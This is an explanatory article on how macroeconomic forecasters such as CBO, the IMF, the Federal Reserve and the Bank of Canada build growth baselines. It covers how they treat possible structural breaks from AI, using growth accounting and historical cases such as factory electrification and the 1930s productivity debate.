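# How institutional macroeconomic forecasters handle possible structural breaks from new technologies

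## What a macroeconomic forecast contains and what counts as a structural break

A macroeconomic forecast projects a whole economy's output, inflation, employment and interest rates. Central banks, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank, national budget offices and private research firms publish these forecasts, and governments, investors and companies use them to plan. Most forecasts assume that past growth rates will continue, with adjustments for changes that forecasters already expect, such as an ageing population or a new tax law. If a new technology causes a lasting change in how fast the economy grows, past averages become a poor guide. Economists call such a change a structural break.

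Steam, electricity and computers each posed this problem, and artificial intelligence (AI) poses it now. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a statement whose signatories include sixteen Nobel laureates, warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It had nearly 2,000 signatories within two days, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares projections for the US Congress, does not expect a change on that scale. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that US output will grow by an average of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036, including some productivity gain from AI.

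### Who forecasts, how far ahead and for what

Central banks forecast in order to set interest rates. Rate changes take a year or two to work through to prices, so central banks focus most on the next few years. At the US Federal Reserve, the officials who attend rate-setting meetings submit projections every quarter for the current year, the next two years and an undated "longer run". The FRED Blog's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections, June 2026* (2026) reports 18 sets of projections out of a possible 19, because the new chair, Kevin Warsh, did not submit any.

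The IMF covers the world economy and uses its forecasts to advise member governments. In October 2026 it expected the world economy to grow 3.1% that year and 3.4% in 2027 (Kurtenbach, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026).

Budget offices have to look further ahead, because tax and pension laws commit money for decades. CBO's main projections cover the current year and the following ten. CBO uses them mainly for its ten-year budget projections and its analyses of proposed laws (Betz 2025, *CBO's Economic Forecast*).

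Private forecasting firms sell forecasts to clients or publish them to attract business. S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Global Economic Outlook* (2026) is typical and covers growth in the large economies, commodity prices and long-term interest rates. Forecasters also follow each other's forecasts. CBO publishes its forecasts alongside those of the Federal Reserve and Blue Chip Economic Indicators, a monthly publication that collects more than 40 private forecasts. The World Bank's *Global Monthly July 2026* (2026) tracks the private consensus on world growth.

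An institution's baseline is the central projection it publishes. It always rests on stated assumptions, and readers who skip them can badly misread the numbers. CBO (2026) assumes that tax and spending laws generally stay as they are, including changes already scheduled. Betz gives the example of the federal deduction for state and local taxes, which was capped at $40,000 in 2025 and will be capped at $10,000 after 2029 under current law. CBO includes the economic effects of that drop in its forecast whether or not anyone expects Congress to let it happen. For its October 2026 forecast, the IMF assumed that oil would average $96 a barrel, that oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz would resume by March, and that the boom in AI demand would cool. Sometimes the assumptions are too uncertain to support a baseline. In April 2026, during a war in the Middle East, the IMF's *World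 Economic Outlook* instead offered a "reference forecast", which assumed that the war would stay limited and that its disruptions would fade by mid-year.

Forecasts can also include assumptions about technology. According to the IMF's *Press Briefing Transcript* (2026), the July baseline assumed that the AI investment cycle would slow from its current pace and included no separate boost to productivity from AI. To see what would happen under other assumptions, forecasters build scenarios, which are consistent alternative paths for the economy.

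### Potential output and productivity

Almost every baseline relies on an estimate of potential output, the output an economy can sustain without rising inflation. The difference between actual and potential output is the output gap. An economy can run above its potential for a while, with factories on extra shifts and employers competing for scarce workers. CBO notes that this risks higher inflation, and that inflation generally recedes when a slowdown pushes output below potential.

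A one- or two-year growth forecast is largely a forecast of the gap between actual and potential output, which depends on whether the economy is entering or recovering from a recession. Over longer periods, the gap has almost no effect on the growth forecast. For the second half of its ten-year window, CBO projects that actual output will grow at the same rate as potential output and remain about half a percent below it, in line with the long-run average gap. A ten-year growth forecast is therefore mostly a forecast of potential output, which is where the effects of a new technology would have to be included.

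Potential output grows when people work more hours or produce more per hour. Output per hour worked is called labour productivity. RAND divides the sources of its growth into a more skilled workforce, more or better equipment per worker (capital deepening), and growth in total factor productivity (TFP). TFP is output per unit of labour and capital combined, and its growth is the part of output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of labour and capital.

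The growth-accounting identity puts the pieces together:

output growth = TFP growth + (capital share × capital growth) + (labour share × labour growth)

The shares are the fractions of national income that go to owners of capital and to workers, and they add up to one. The formula comes from a standard production function, Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a), where Y is output, K capital, L hours worked, A the level of TFP and a the capital share. Taking logarithms and then rates of change turns the product into a sum. Income shares can be the weights because, in competitive markets, an input's earnings reflect how much it adds to output.

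Suppose that capital's share is one third, capital grows by 2.4% a year, hours grow by 0.6%, and output grows by 2.1%. Capital then accounts for 0.8 points of growth and labour for 0.4. The remaining 0.9 points are TFP growth. Because TFP growth is calculated as a remainder and not observed directly, it includes better technology and better management along with every error in measuring the other terms.

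The identity also shows that a technology can raise growth without raising TFP. If companies rush to build data centres and capital growth in the example goes from 2.4% to 3.9%, output growth rises by half a percentage point for as long as the building continues. Forecasters have to work out which term raised growth, because an investment boom usually ends sooner than a wave of invention. The source also matters for interest rates, because faster productivity growth tends to raise the neutral rate, the real interest rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. CBO cites faster productivity growth as one reason it expects US interest rates to stay above their averages of the past decade.

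### Breaks in the trend

A structural break is a lasting change in the relations or average growth rates that forecasters hold fixed in their models. In the simplest case, growth each year equals a constant average plus random noise, until the average moves to a new value at some date. A relation can also break, for example through a change in labour's share of income, which is one of the weights in the growth-accounting identity. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, summarises a model by Pascual Restrepo in which machines can do all essential work and labour's share approaches zero. The identity would still hold in that economy, but a forecaster using the old weights would get the wrong answer.

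Averages have changed considerably even without anything so drastic. *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (Swagel, 2026) gives CBO's estimates of US potential growth since 1950. CBO measures productivity here as output per member of the labour force, which differs slightly from output per hour.

| Period | Growth of potential labour force (% a year) | Growth of potential productivity (% a year) | Growth of potential GDP (% a year) |
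|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1973 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 1974–1981 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| 1982–1990 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| 1991–2001 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 2002–2007 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 2008–2025 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 2026–2030 (projected) | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 2031–2036 (projected) | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

After 1973, productivity growth fell by 1.7 percentage points, but potential GDP growth fell by only 0.9 points because the labour force was expanding unusually fast. Anyone looking only at total output would have underestimated the productivity slowdown.

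It is hard to tell whether a change is lasting, as the definition requires. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago writing for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), describes how US labour productivity jumped and then fell back during the Covid pandemic. He attributes most of this to measurement problems, because the mix of people at work changed and so did how intensively firms used their resources. Since mid-2022, however, productivity has grown by about 2.2% a year, against 1.5% in the 2010s. This might be a break, but four years of data are not enough to tell. The date of a break is usually uncertain too. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, counts tests for breaks of unknown timing among the innovations that transformed the statistical analysis of economic time series.

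### Level effects and growth effects

Even a real acceleration can have very different long-run implications, depending on whether it is a level effect (a one-time gain in output, spread over some years) or a growth effect (a lasting rise in the growth rate).

If a new technology raises an economy's growth rate from 1.8% to 2.8% a year, output after ten years is about 10% higher than it would otherwise have been. If growth then drops back to 1.8%, the technology has had a level effect, meaning that output stays permanently 10% above its old path. If growth stays at 2.8%, the gap reaches 22% after twenty years and 34% after thirty, and the economy doubles in size every 25 years instead of every 39.

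The two paths are identical for the first ten years, so a forecaster cannot use growth data from that decade to tell them apart. The forecaster has to choose between them based on a view about the technology, in particular whether it will keep generating new improvements or run out of uses.

The choice matters more over longer horizons. CBO expects federal debt to rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 120% in 2036. With 10% more GDP and the same dollars of debt, the 2036 figure would be about 109%, before counting any extra tax revenue, whether the extra growth then stops or continues. But CBO projects debt out to 2056, when it reaches 175% of GDP, and over thirty years it makes a very large difference whether the extra growth continues.

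A growth effect isn't always larger than a level effect, though. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several published views of AI and growth. In one, AI adds 7% to output over ten years and growth then returns to its historical trend of 2.07%. In another, AI adds 0.12 percentage points to annual growth from 2026 onwards. The permanent change would take more than half a century to raise output by as much as the temporary one.

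### The most likely, the middle and the average outcome

A baseline is usually a single number that represents a range of possible outcomes. CBO's central figure for US growth in 2026 is 2.2%, the midpoint of a range from 0.5% to 3.9% that it gives a roughly two-thirds chance of containing the outcome. When a distribution is symmetric like this, with a single peak, its mode, median and mean are the same. In a lopsided distribution they can differ, and "central" could refer to any of them. The mode is the most likely outcome, the median is the value that outcomes are equally likely to fall above or below, and the mean is the average of all outcomes, weighted by probability.

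A forecaster might believe, for instance, that average growth over the next decade has a 45% chance of being 1.8%, a 30% chance of being 2.2%, a 20% chance of being 2.8%, and a 5% chance of being 10% because AI turns out to be enormously productive. The mode is 1.8%, the median 2.2% and the mean about 2.5%, and each is a valid summary of the same beliefs. If the extreme outcome were 30% growth instead of 10%, the mean would rise to about 3.5%, but the mode and median would not change.

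Institutions differ in which of these they publish. CBO (2026) aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, which is a median. Federal Reserve officials each submit the outcome they consider most likely, which is a mode, and the committee publishes the median of those modes. A small chance of explosive growth would not show up in either forecast, however seriously the forecasters took it. An unremarkable baseline is therefore weak evidence that the forecasters have ruled out a radical outcome.

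### From general-purpose technologies to transformative AI

Most inventions are too small to change a country's growth rate. Those that have changed one are mostly general-purpose technologies, which spread across most industries, keep improving, and prompt further inventions. *AI Paradox*, a Bank of Canada staff paper (Brault, Yang and Haghighi, 2026), lists steam, electricity, computers and the internet as examples, and reports that AI increasingly looks like another. Such technologies take effect slowly because firms have to redesign their operations before they see much benefit. Electricity took about forty years to show up in US manufacturing productivity.

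The effects have also been moderate by the standards of today's AI debate. Syverson estimates that past booms of this sort raised annual productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two. The boom of 1995 to 2004 brought US labour productivity growth to nearly 3% a year. Brault and colleagues cite estimates that AI will add between 0.15 and 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth in the G7 countries over the next decade. The top of that range would match the best decades on record. Some AI enthusiasts talk of 5 to 10 points, which Syverson notes no economy has yet experienced.

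"Transformative AI" is the usual term for a larger change, but writers disagree about how large and about what to measure. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, trace the term to Holden Karnofsky, who used it in 2016 for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. They find that the term is also used for much smaller changes, and propose three levels of transformation. Their examples are nuclear weapons, which transformed war and diplomacy without being a general-purpose technology; electricity, which changed daily life broadly; and the Industrial Revolution, which changed the course of economic growth.

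Some definitions are based on what the machines can do. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, sets the threshold at replacing humans in at least half of economically useful work. Agrawal and colleagues describe systems that match or exceed human thinking in virtually all domains. Other definitions are based on the economic result. Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal require TFP growth of at least three to five times its historical rate, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds 130% of its previous peak. Measuring from the peak excludes rebounds after a war or depression. At 30% a year, output doubles in under three years.

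AI could meet a definition based on ability years before it meets one based on economic growth. Ben Jones, whose work Agrawal and colleagues also summarise, argues that physical experiments, regulatory approval and slow adoption would hold back innovation even if machine intelligence were unlimited. For a macroeconomic forecaster, the useful definition combines ability and growth: AI that can do most economically valuable work and could push growth outside its historical range. The effect on growth need only be possible, because a forecaster may accept that such AI is coming and still expect a decade of ordinary growth.

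## Building the baseline and choosing the productivity trend

Most institutions use the production-function method to project growth ten years ahead. They project labour, capital and TFP separately, combine them with the growth-accounting identity to get potential output, and assume that actual output will return to potential within a few years. Labour is the easiest input to project because most people who will be working in 2036 are already alive. TFP is the hardest because it is a residual, and most forecasters extend some average of its past growth.

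### CBO's method, step by step

CBO starts with the potential labour force, which depends on how many adults there are and what share of them want to work. The Federal Reserve's *Labor force growth, breakeven employment, and potential GDP growth* (2026) splits labour force growth into the same two parts. Its chart shows that the labour force grew by around 2.5 to 3% a year during the 1970s and that growth has generally declined since. In its February 2026 baseline, CBO expects the participation rate to fall from 62.5% in 2025 to 61.9% in 2036 as the population ages.

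Even labour force projections can go wrong quickly when immigration policy changes. In January 2025, CBO (2025) projected that the potential labour force would grow by 0.9% a year from 2025 to 2029. A year later it projected 0.4% for 2026 to 2030. Its projection of potential GDP growth fell only from 2.2% to 2.1%, because it raised projected growth in output per worker from 1.3% to 1.6%. Part of that increase probably comes from the smaller labour force, which leaves more capital per worker, and part is an allowance for AI, which AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* puts at 0.1 percentage points.

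The second input is capital. CBO projects business investment, allows for old equipment wearing out, and estimates the flow of services that the remaining machines, software and buildings provide. A dollar's worth of computers counts for more services per year than a dollar's worth of warehouse because it has to earn back its cost in a few years rather than decades. Investment depends on taxes and interest rates, which depend on the economy and the federal budget. In *Estimating and Projecting Potential Output Using CBO's Forecasting Growth Model*, Shackleton (2018) explains that the growth model helps CBO keep its labour and capital projections consistent with its projections of taxes on the income they earn.

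The third input is potential TFP, which is TFP with the effects of the business cycle removed. CBO projects it for the nonfarm business sector, which produces roughly three-quarters of US GDP. The table shows CBO's January 2025 estimates of how many percentage points each input adds to annual growth in that sector's potential output.

| Period | Hours worked | Capital services | TFP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
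| 1950–1973 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| 1974–1981 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| 1982–1990 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| 1991–2001 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| 2002–2007 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 2008–2024 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 2025–2029 (projected) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| 2030–2035 (projected) | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

(Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

In the last row, CBO expects hours to grow by 0.5% a year and capital services by 2.2%. Weighted by their income shares, they contribute 0.3 and 0.7 percentage points. TFP contributes its full 1.1 points, more than half of the total. CBO then adds the rest of the economy, including government and nonprofits, and gets potential GDP growth of 1.9%.

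The last step is to bring actual output back to potential. For the early years, CBO uses a macroeconometric model, a large set of equations estimated from past data on spending, hiring, prices and interest rates. In the February 2026 baseline, unemployment peaks at 4.6% in 2026 and in 2032 returns to 4.2%, CBO's estimate of the rate without a boom or slump. CBO said in 2015 that it projects the business cycle only for roughly the first half of the ten-year projection.

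Forecasters also have to carry the effects of policy changes from the short-run analysis into the long-run one. For the tax and spending law that Congress passed in 2025, CBO (2026) based its estimates for the first two years entirely on a short-term model, in which the law affects GDP mainly through demand. For 2027, 2028 and 2029, it gave that model weights of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25, and gave the remaining weight to a growth model in which the law affects GDP through labour, capital and TFP.

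Forecasts that assume output returns to potential depend on an accurate estimate of potential. In 2007, CBO projected that the economy in 2017 would be about 13% larger than it turned out to be, according to Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ulate. Much of the gap between actual and potential output eventually closed because CBO lowered its estimate of potential. Technology accounted for only part of the errors. CEPR's *CBO Keeps Revising Down Potential GDP* reports that, by CBO's estimates, weak investment took 0.37 percentage points a year off potential growth in the nonfarm business sector. The shortfall in TFP growth was smaller, with growth of 1.33% a year against an expected 1.50%.

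### The 25-year average and the adjustments to it

A new technology enters CBO's baseline mainly through potential TFP. Betz explained that, as of July 2025, CBO based its long-run projection on a weighted average of TFP growth over the past 25 years. It then added the effects of any policies or economic changes that "deviate significantly" from those of that period.

A 25-year average responds slowly to a break. If TFP growth jumps from 1.1% to 2.1% a year and stays there, an average that weights all years equally rises by only 0.04 percentage points a year. After five years, the forecaster would still be projecting 1.3%. Giving more weight to recent years would speed this up, but would also make the projection more sensitive to a few unusual years.

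CBO uses the additions to get around this problem. Most of them concern policy, where CBO can draw on research into similar changes. For example, it estimates that an extra dollar of public infrastructure raises potential GDP by 12.4 cents on average, and it counts that gain as productivity. CBO also adjusted TFP for the immigration surge of the early 2020s. It raised TFP because more scientists and engineers meant more innovation, an effect that builds over ten years, but lowered it over the first five years because the new workers were younger and less educated on average.

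Adding a new technology's effect to the forecast is harder because the 25-year average already includes gains from earlier technologies, such as the internet, smartphones and cloud computing for a forecast made in 2026. If AI only replaces these as the main source of new ideas, the average already accounts for it, and adding AI's full effect would count the same growth twice. Forecasters should add only the growth AI will produce beyond what earlier technologies did, which they can't estimate from historical data.

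Staff can also use judgement to keep a burst of growth out of the trend. In 2009, CBO listed among its key assumptions an adjustment for the "unusually rapid" growth of TFP between 2001 and 2003. A CBO series called "Temporarily Faster Growth", in CEIC's commercial database *United States NIPA 2013*, appears to record this kind of adjustment. It stands at 100 in 2000 and 102.75 in 2023. If so, CBO treated the burst as a level effect, keeping TFP 2.75% higher without projecting the faster growth forward.

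Outside economists see these judgements before CBO publishes. At a meeting of CBO's advisers on 31 October 2025, staff presented their work on forecasting TFP and a preliminary version of the whole forecast, according to the meeting's agenda (CBO 2025). Jonathan Haskel, an economist at Imperial College London, commented on the TFP work. CBO stopped taking in new economic data on 3 December.

Some critics think this approach is too cautious. The Cato Institute's *Could CBO Be Underestimating GDP Growth* calls extrapolating from historical trends "just lazy" and points out that CBO failed to foresee growth of 4.4% a year in both 1983–1989 and 1996–2000. CBO concedes that TFP is especially hard to project because it is, by definition, unexplained growth. Cato is right that a forecast based on past averages will miss a boom. But extrapolating from past averages also made CBO too optimistic after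 2007, so the record doesn't support always forecasting above the average.

The White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026) projects growth of 3.0% a year over eleven years, against CBO's 1.8%. The two forecasts use different policy assumptions, since administrations assume that Congress will enact the president's proposals. But with a labour force like CBO's, TFP would have to grow about twice as fast as CBO's 1.1% to produce 3.0% growth, even if investment rose along with output.

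### Where the sample starts

CBO's estimates also show how much the choice of years matters. The next table gives average potential TFP growth from three starting years through 2024. CBO publishes averages for periods, so the figures starting in 1995 and 2005 assume that growth was constant within each period. The last column adds CBO's projected contributions from hours (0.4 points) and capital (0.7 points) for 2025 to 2035.

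| Sample starts in | Average TFP growth to 2024 (% a year) | Implied growth of nonfarm business potential output (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 1995 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 2005 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The 1950 sample gives the most optimistic result because it includes the post-war boom. It implies that business output in 2035 would be a little over 2% higher than the 2005 sample implies, and the difference would be larger if the extra output led to more investment. An equally weighted average of the years 2000 to 2024 comes to 1.1%, the same as CBO's projection.

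These differences are modest because all three samples end with the same 17 slow years. Shorter samples differ much more. On CBO's current estimates, TFP growth averaged 1.7% in 1950–1973 and 0.6% in 1974–1981, and a forecaster using only one of those periods would project its average forward. A long sample smooths out such swings, but it may average over economies that worked quite differently. Forecasters who use a short sample pick up a break sooner but may mistake a lucky decade for a permanent change. Some use statistical filters that let the trend drift over time, though they then have to decide how fast it can drift.

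Forecasters can't settle on a trend from history alone, because estimates of past potential growth keep changing. In January 2025, CBO put potential GDP growth for 2002–2007 at 2.3% a year. By February 2026 it had raised this to 2.4%, 18 years after the period ended. Guisinger, Owyang and Shell (2018) point out in *Comparing Measures of Potential Output* that potential output is never observed, so estimates can't be checked against a true value. They instead compared six measures by the interest rates each would imply under a standard version of the Taylor rule, which sets rates according to inflation and the output gap.

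### The Bank of Canada's annual assessment

The Bank of Canada estimates potential output once a year to support its interest-rate decisions. It looks only a few years ahead, so the very long run matters less than it does for CBO, and the starting point matters more.

de Munnik, Muiruri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing global potential output growth*, set out the formula that the Bank's staff use for other economies:

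output growth = capital share × growth of capital per unit of labour + labour growth + TFP growth

The staff calculate labour input from the working-age population, the participation rate, the unemployment rate and average hours. They then rearrange the earlier growth-accounting identity to calculate TFP growth as the residual. They replace labour and TFP with their trends to remove the business cycle, but use the actual capital stock because it determines what the economy can produce now.

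A new technology can therefore enter the forecast through the capital stock, as companies invest in it, or through trend TFP, as using it makes them more efficient. De Munnik and colleagues include both channels for the United States. They calculate AI's effect on TFP separately, from estimates of how many tasks AI can affect and how much it saves on each, and add the result to the trend.

*Potential output in Canada* (Chernoff, Houle and colleagues, 2026) divides potential growth into trend labour input and trend labour productivity. In 2026, labour input falls by 0.3% and productivity rises by 1.5%, so potential output grows by 1.2%. Potential output growth rises to 1.8% in 2029, mostly because labour input recovers, while productivity growth is again 1.5%.

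The assessment also shows how much a forecast can change in a year. Statistics Canada revised its figures for GDP and the capital stock, and GDP at the end of 2025 turned out 3.2% higher than the Bank's staff had expected. In response, they raised their estimate of potential output in 2025 by 1.4%. They also concluded that investment had more momentum than they had thought, which added 0.2 percentage points a year to projected growth for 2026–2029. A weaker population outlook and a weak job market each subtracted 0.2 points.

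The treatment of US tariffs shows how staff use judgement. Chernoff and colleagues assume that tariffs will reduce trend TFP by about 0.4% at the peak, as factories close and workers change industries, but by only 0.1% in the long run. The staff took this path from a model of trade between industries and countries. An average of past TFP growth would not produce it. They handled AI similarly, adding 0.2 percentage points a year based on a separate calculation.

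The Bank publishes a range around its estimates, from 1.3% to 2.3% for 2029, which its staff construct by adding up risks from population, AI and tariffs. Faster or more profitable AI adoption adds only 0.2 points a year, and the underlying estimates assume current AI capabilities. The range therefore covers moderate errors in the Bank's assumptions but not the possible effects of more capable AI, so 2.3% is not an upper limit on what AI could deliver.

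### Models with a built-in trend

Central banks also use large economic models to work out how households, companies and financial markets would respond to events. FRB/US, which the Federal Reserve Board has used since 1996, describes the US economy with several hundred equations. Its supply side resembles CBO's in that potential output depends on labour, capital and trend productivity.

The Fed's FRB/US model takes trend productivity from outside its behavioural equations. A user who raises the trend can trace the consequences in detail. Households expecting higher incomes spend more, companies invest more, and interest rates may have to rise before the extra output arrives. But the model won't predict a productivity boom unless someone adds it to the assumptions. The baseline that the Fed distributes with the model follows officials' published projections, so its long-run growth rate is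 ultimately their judgement.

Forecasters apply judgement to the other equations through add factors. If an equation predicts too little investment because it was estimated before the AI boom, the staff can add an amount to its result each quarter, but they then have to decide how quickly to remove it. The Fed staff base their forecast mainly on judgement and often use FRB/US to explore alternatives to it.

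Many central banks also have a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, in which households and companies plan ahead while random shocks hit the economy. These models usually have a balanced growth path, along which output, consumption, investment and wages grow at the same constant rate. In their well-known model of the US economy, Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters (2007) estimated this rate at about 0.43% a quarter per person, or 1.7% a year. They used data for 1966 to 2004 and started from a prior belief that the rate was close to 0.4% a quarter.

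Technology can still surprise people in the Smets–Wouters model, but the surprise always fades:

technology gap this quarter = 0.95 × technology gap last quarter + new shock

The technology gap is the distance between actual technology and its trend. If an invention raises productivity, about 36% of the gain remains after five years and 13% after ten. The model therefore rules out a permanent increase in either the growth rate or the level of productivity. This may be harmless in a two-year forecast, but over a decade it would poorly describe the effects of a technology like electricity. Other DSGE models, including one at the New York Fed, allow permanent gains in the level of technology, but the growth rate still returns to a fixed average.

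### The IMF and private forecasting firms

The IMF builds the forecasts in its *World Economic Outlook* from those of its country teams, known as desks, rather than from a single model. Each desk forecasts the economy it covers. The Research Department supplies common assumptions, such as oil prices, then adds up the desks' forecasts and checks whether they are consistent. If the combined forecasts imply weaker world trade, for example, desks covering countries that depend on exports may need to lower theirs. The desks revise their numbers, and the process repeats until the national and global forecasts are consistent.

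IMF country desks choose their own methods, so the IMF's world growth figure does not rest on a single sample window or TFP trend. One desk may use a production function, while another relies more on recent growth and expected reforms. The projections usually run about five years, and by the final year most of them depend heavily on the desk's view of potential growth. Letting desks choose works well for a mine opening in one country or a pension reform in another. But when a technology affects every economy at once, some desks might include its effects and others might not, unless the IMF gives them a common assumption.

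Private firms are more likely to use a single global model. Oxford Economics sells one, and Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research, a non-profit, licenses another, NiGEM. Both link national economies through trade and financial markets. In both, demand largely determines output in the short run, but over time output moves back towards a level set by labour, capital and a technology trend.

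The firm's economists choose that trend for each country, often by extending past productivity growth and assuming that poorer countries will gradually catch up with richer ones. They also use add factors when the model's results look implausible. Subscribers can change these inputs and run the model again, so a bank or manufacturer that expects more from AI can enter a faster technology trend and see how the forecasts for growth and interest rates change.

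## Testing the approach on electrification and the 1970s slowdown

No institution modelled electrification while it was changing American industry. CBO and the IMF did not exist yet, and Congress received its first official estimates of national income only in 1934. Economic historians have since reconstructed the productivity figures, which can be used to test how a forecast based on past averages would have performed. The slowdown of about 1973 is a more direct test, because by then the US government was publishing estimates of potential output.

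### Factories built for steam

Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but manufacturing productivity did not start growing rapidly until after the First World War. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), written when economists were wondering why computers had done so little for productivity.

A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to the machines. The machines had to stand near the shafts, in buildings strong enough to hold the shafts up. Most of the first factories to buy electric motors kept this layout. Under "group drive", each motor turned a section of shafting that served several machines. The big gains came with "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor. Owners could then put up light single-storey buildings,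 arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one section without shutting down the whole plant.

Electricity supplied about 10% of the power used in US manufacturing in 1900, according to Damron, in *Gains from factory electrification*. It supplied just over half in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, give two main reasons why electrification took so long. Replacing a steam-era factory that still worked was rarely profitable, and electricity from utilities became much cheaper only after 1914–1917.

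Manufacturing TFP grew by less than 1% a year for about thirty years before 1919, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main manufacturing groups, and most industries also needed less capital per unit of output than before.

A forecaster in 1919 who extended the old trend would have expected manufacturing TFP to rise by at most 10% over the next decade. It rose by 76%, according to John Kendrick's estimates. Even in 1929, an equally weighted 25-year average of TFP growth would still have been below 3% a year, about half the rate of the previous ten years.

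The break was also much harder to see in figures for the whole economy. Kendrick estimated that TFP in the private economy grew 22% over the decade, or about 2% a year. Field (2006), in *Technological Change and U.S. Productivity Growth in the Interwar Years*, calculated that manufacturing contributed 83% of TFP growth outside farming. The acceleration almost disappears when measured over different years. Moses Abramovitz and Paul David estimated TFP growth at 1.28% a year for 1890–1905 and 1.38% for 1905–1927.

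Nobody had these numbers at the time. Kendrick published his study in 1961, more than thirty years after the surge. In its introduction, the economist Solomon Fabricant called the change in trend "one of the most interesting facts before us".

### How much of the surge came from electricity

Forecasters who want to use electricity as a yardstick for AI need to know how much of the surge it caused, but estimates vary widely. David attributed about half of the acceleration in manufacturing TFP to the growth of electric motor capacity. In *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2015) repeated his statistical analysis with new productivity estimates. They found that electrical equipment accounted for 28% of manufacturing TFP growth in the 1920s, even including its indirect benefits to the industries that used it.

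Damron collected records of individual manufacturers in North Carolina and found that those that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that did not. But Ristuccia and Solomou, in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth*, compared manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found no general productivity bonus from electrification. Electrification evidently helped the factories that adopted it, but a national productivity surge also depended on other things.

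In the American case, David and Wright stress the labour market. In the decade before 1914, more than a million European immigrants arrived each year. The war stopped this, and Congress then restricted immigration. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to other prices than they had been a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. This suited the new factories, where an unreliable worker could hold up the whole production line.

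An economist in 1900 who correctly predicted that electricity would transform manufacturing would still have had trouble predicting when. To get the timing right, the economist would have had to foresee cheap power from utilities, an investment boom and the end of mass immigration.

### Forecasting in the 1920s and 1930s

Commercial forecasters in the 1920s mostly tried to predict booms and slumps. Roger Babson, who sold a popular forecasting service, plotted an index of business activity around a line of normal growth. He believed, by analogy with Newton's law of action and reaction, that a boom above the line had to be followed by an equally large slump below it. The Harvard Economic Service tracked three curves, for speculation, business activity and the money market, and expected them to turn in that order. Its statistician, Warren Persons, first removed the long-run trend and the seasonal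 pattern from each series. This was sensible for studying recessions, but any lasting effect of electrification would have been in the trend he removed.

Irving Fisher, a Yale economist who also sold economic data, paid more attention to technology. Around the time of the 1929 crash, he argued that invention and better management justified high share prices. He was right that productivity would keep rising, but demand and share prices collapsed anyway, which shows that a forecaster can be right about potential output and still be badly wrong about actual output.

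By the late 1930s, the worry was that technology was no longer driving growth. Alvin Hansen, a Harvard economist, set out his stagnation thesis in *Full Recovery or Stagnation?* (1938) and in a lecture to the American Economic Association published the next year. He argued that new inventions, new territory and a growing population had led companies to invest heavily in the past. But the frontier had closed, population growth had roughly halved since the 1920s, and no new industry was absorbing as much capital as railways and cars had. Without enough investment, Hansen expected recoveries to be weak and unemployment to persist.

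The economic historian Alexander Field later concluded that technology had been advancing unusually fast while Hansen was writing. In *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (2003), Field used Kendrick's data to calculate that private nonfarm TFP grew 2.31% a year from 1929 to 1941, compared with 2.02% from 1919 to 1929.

This result depends on the end date. Kendrick stopped at 1937 and found productivity growth of only 1.6% a year in the private economy. But unemployment was 14.3% in 1937, and productivity tends to look worse when an economy is running far below capacity. Field used 1941, when unemployment was down to 9.9% and most US wartime military spending was still to come.

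*The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* (2026), also by Field, gives three main causes: factories finished switching to electric power, governments built roads, bridges and dams, and companies expanded research. Industrial research and development employed 10,918 people in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940, and DuPont's chemists invented nylon.

Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, dispute that TFP grew fastest in the 1930s. They argue that Kendrick underestimated how much workers' education had improved and so credited too much growth to TFP. They put TFP growth at 1.86% a year for 1929–1941, below the 1.98% of 1948–1960 and the 2.21% of 1960–1973. The lower estimate changes how the decades rank, but it doesn't support the idea that technology had stalled. At 1.86% a year, the same labour and capital could produce about 25%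 more in 1941 than in 1929.

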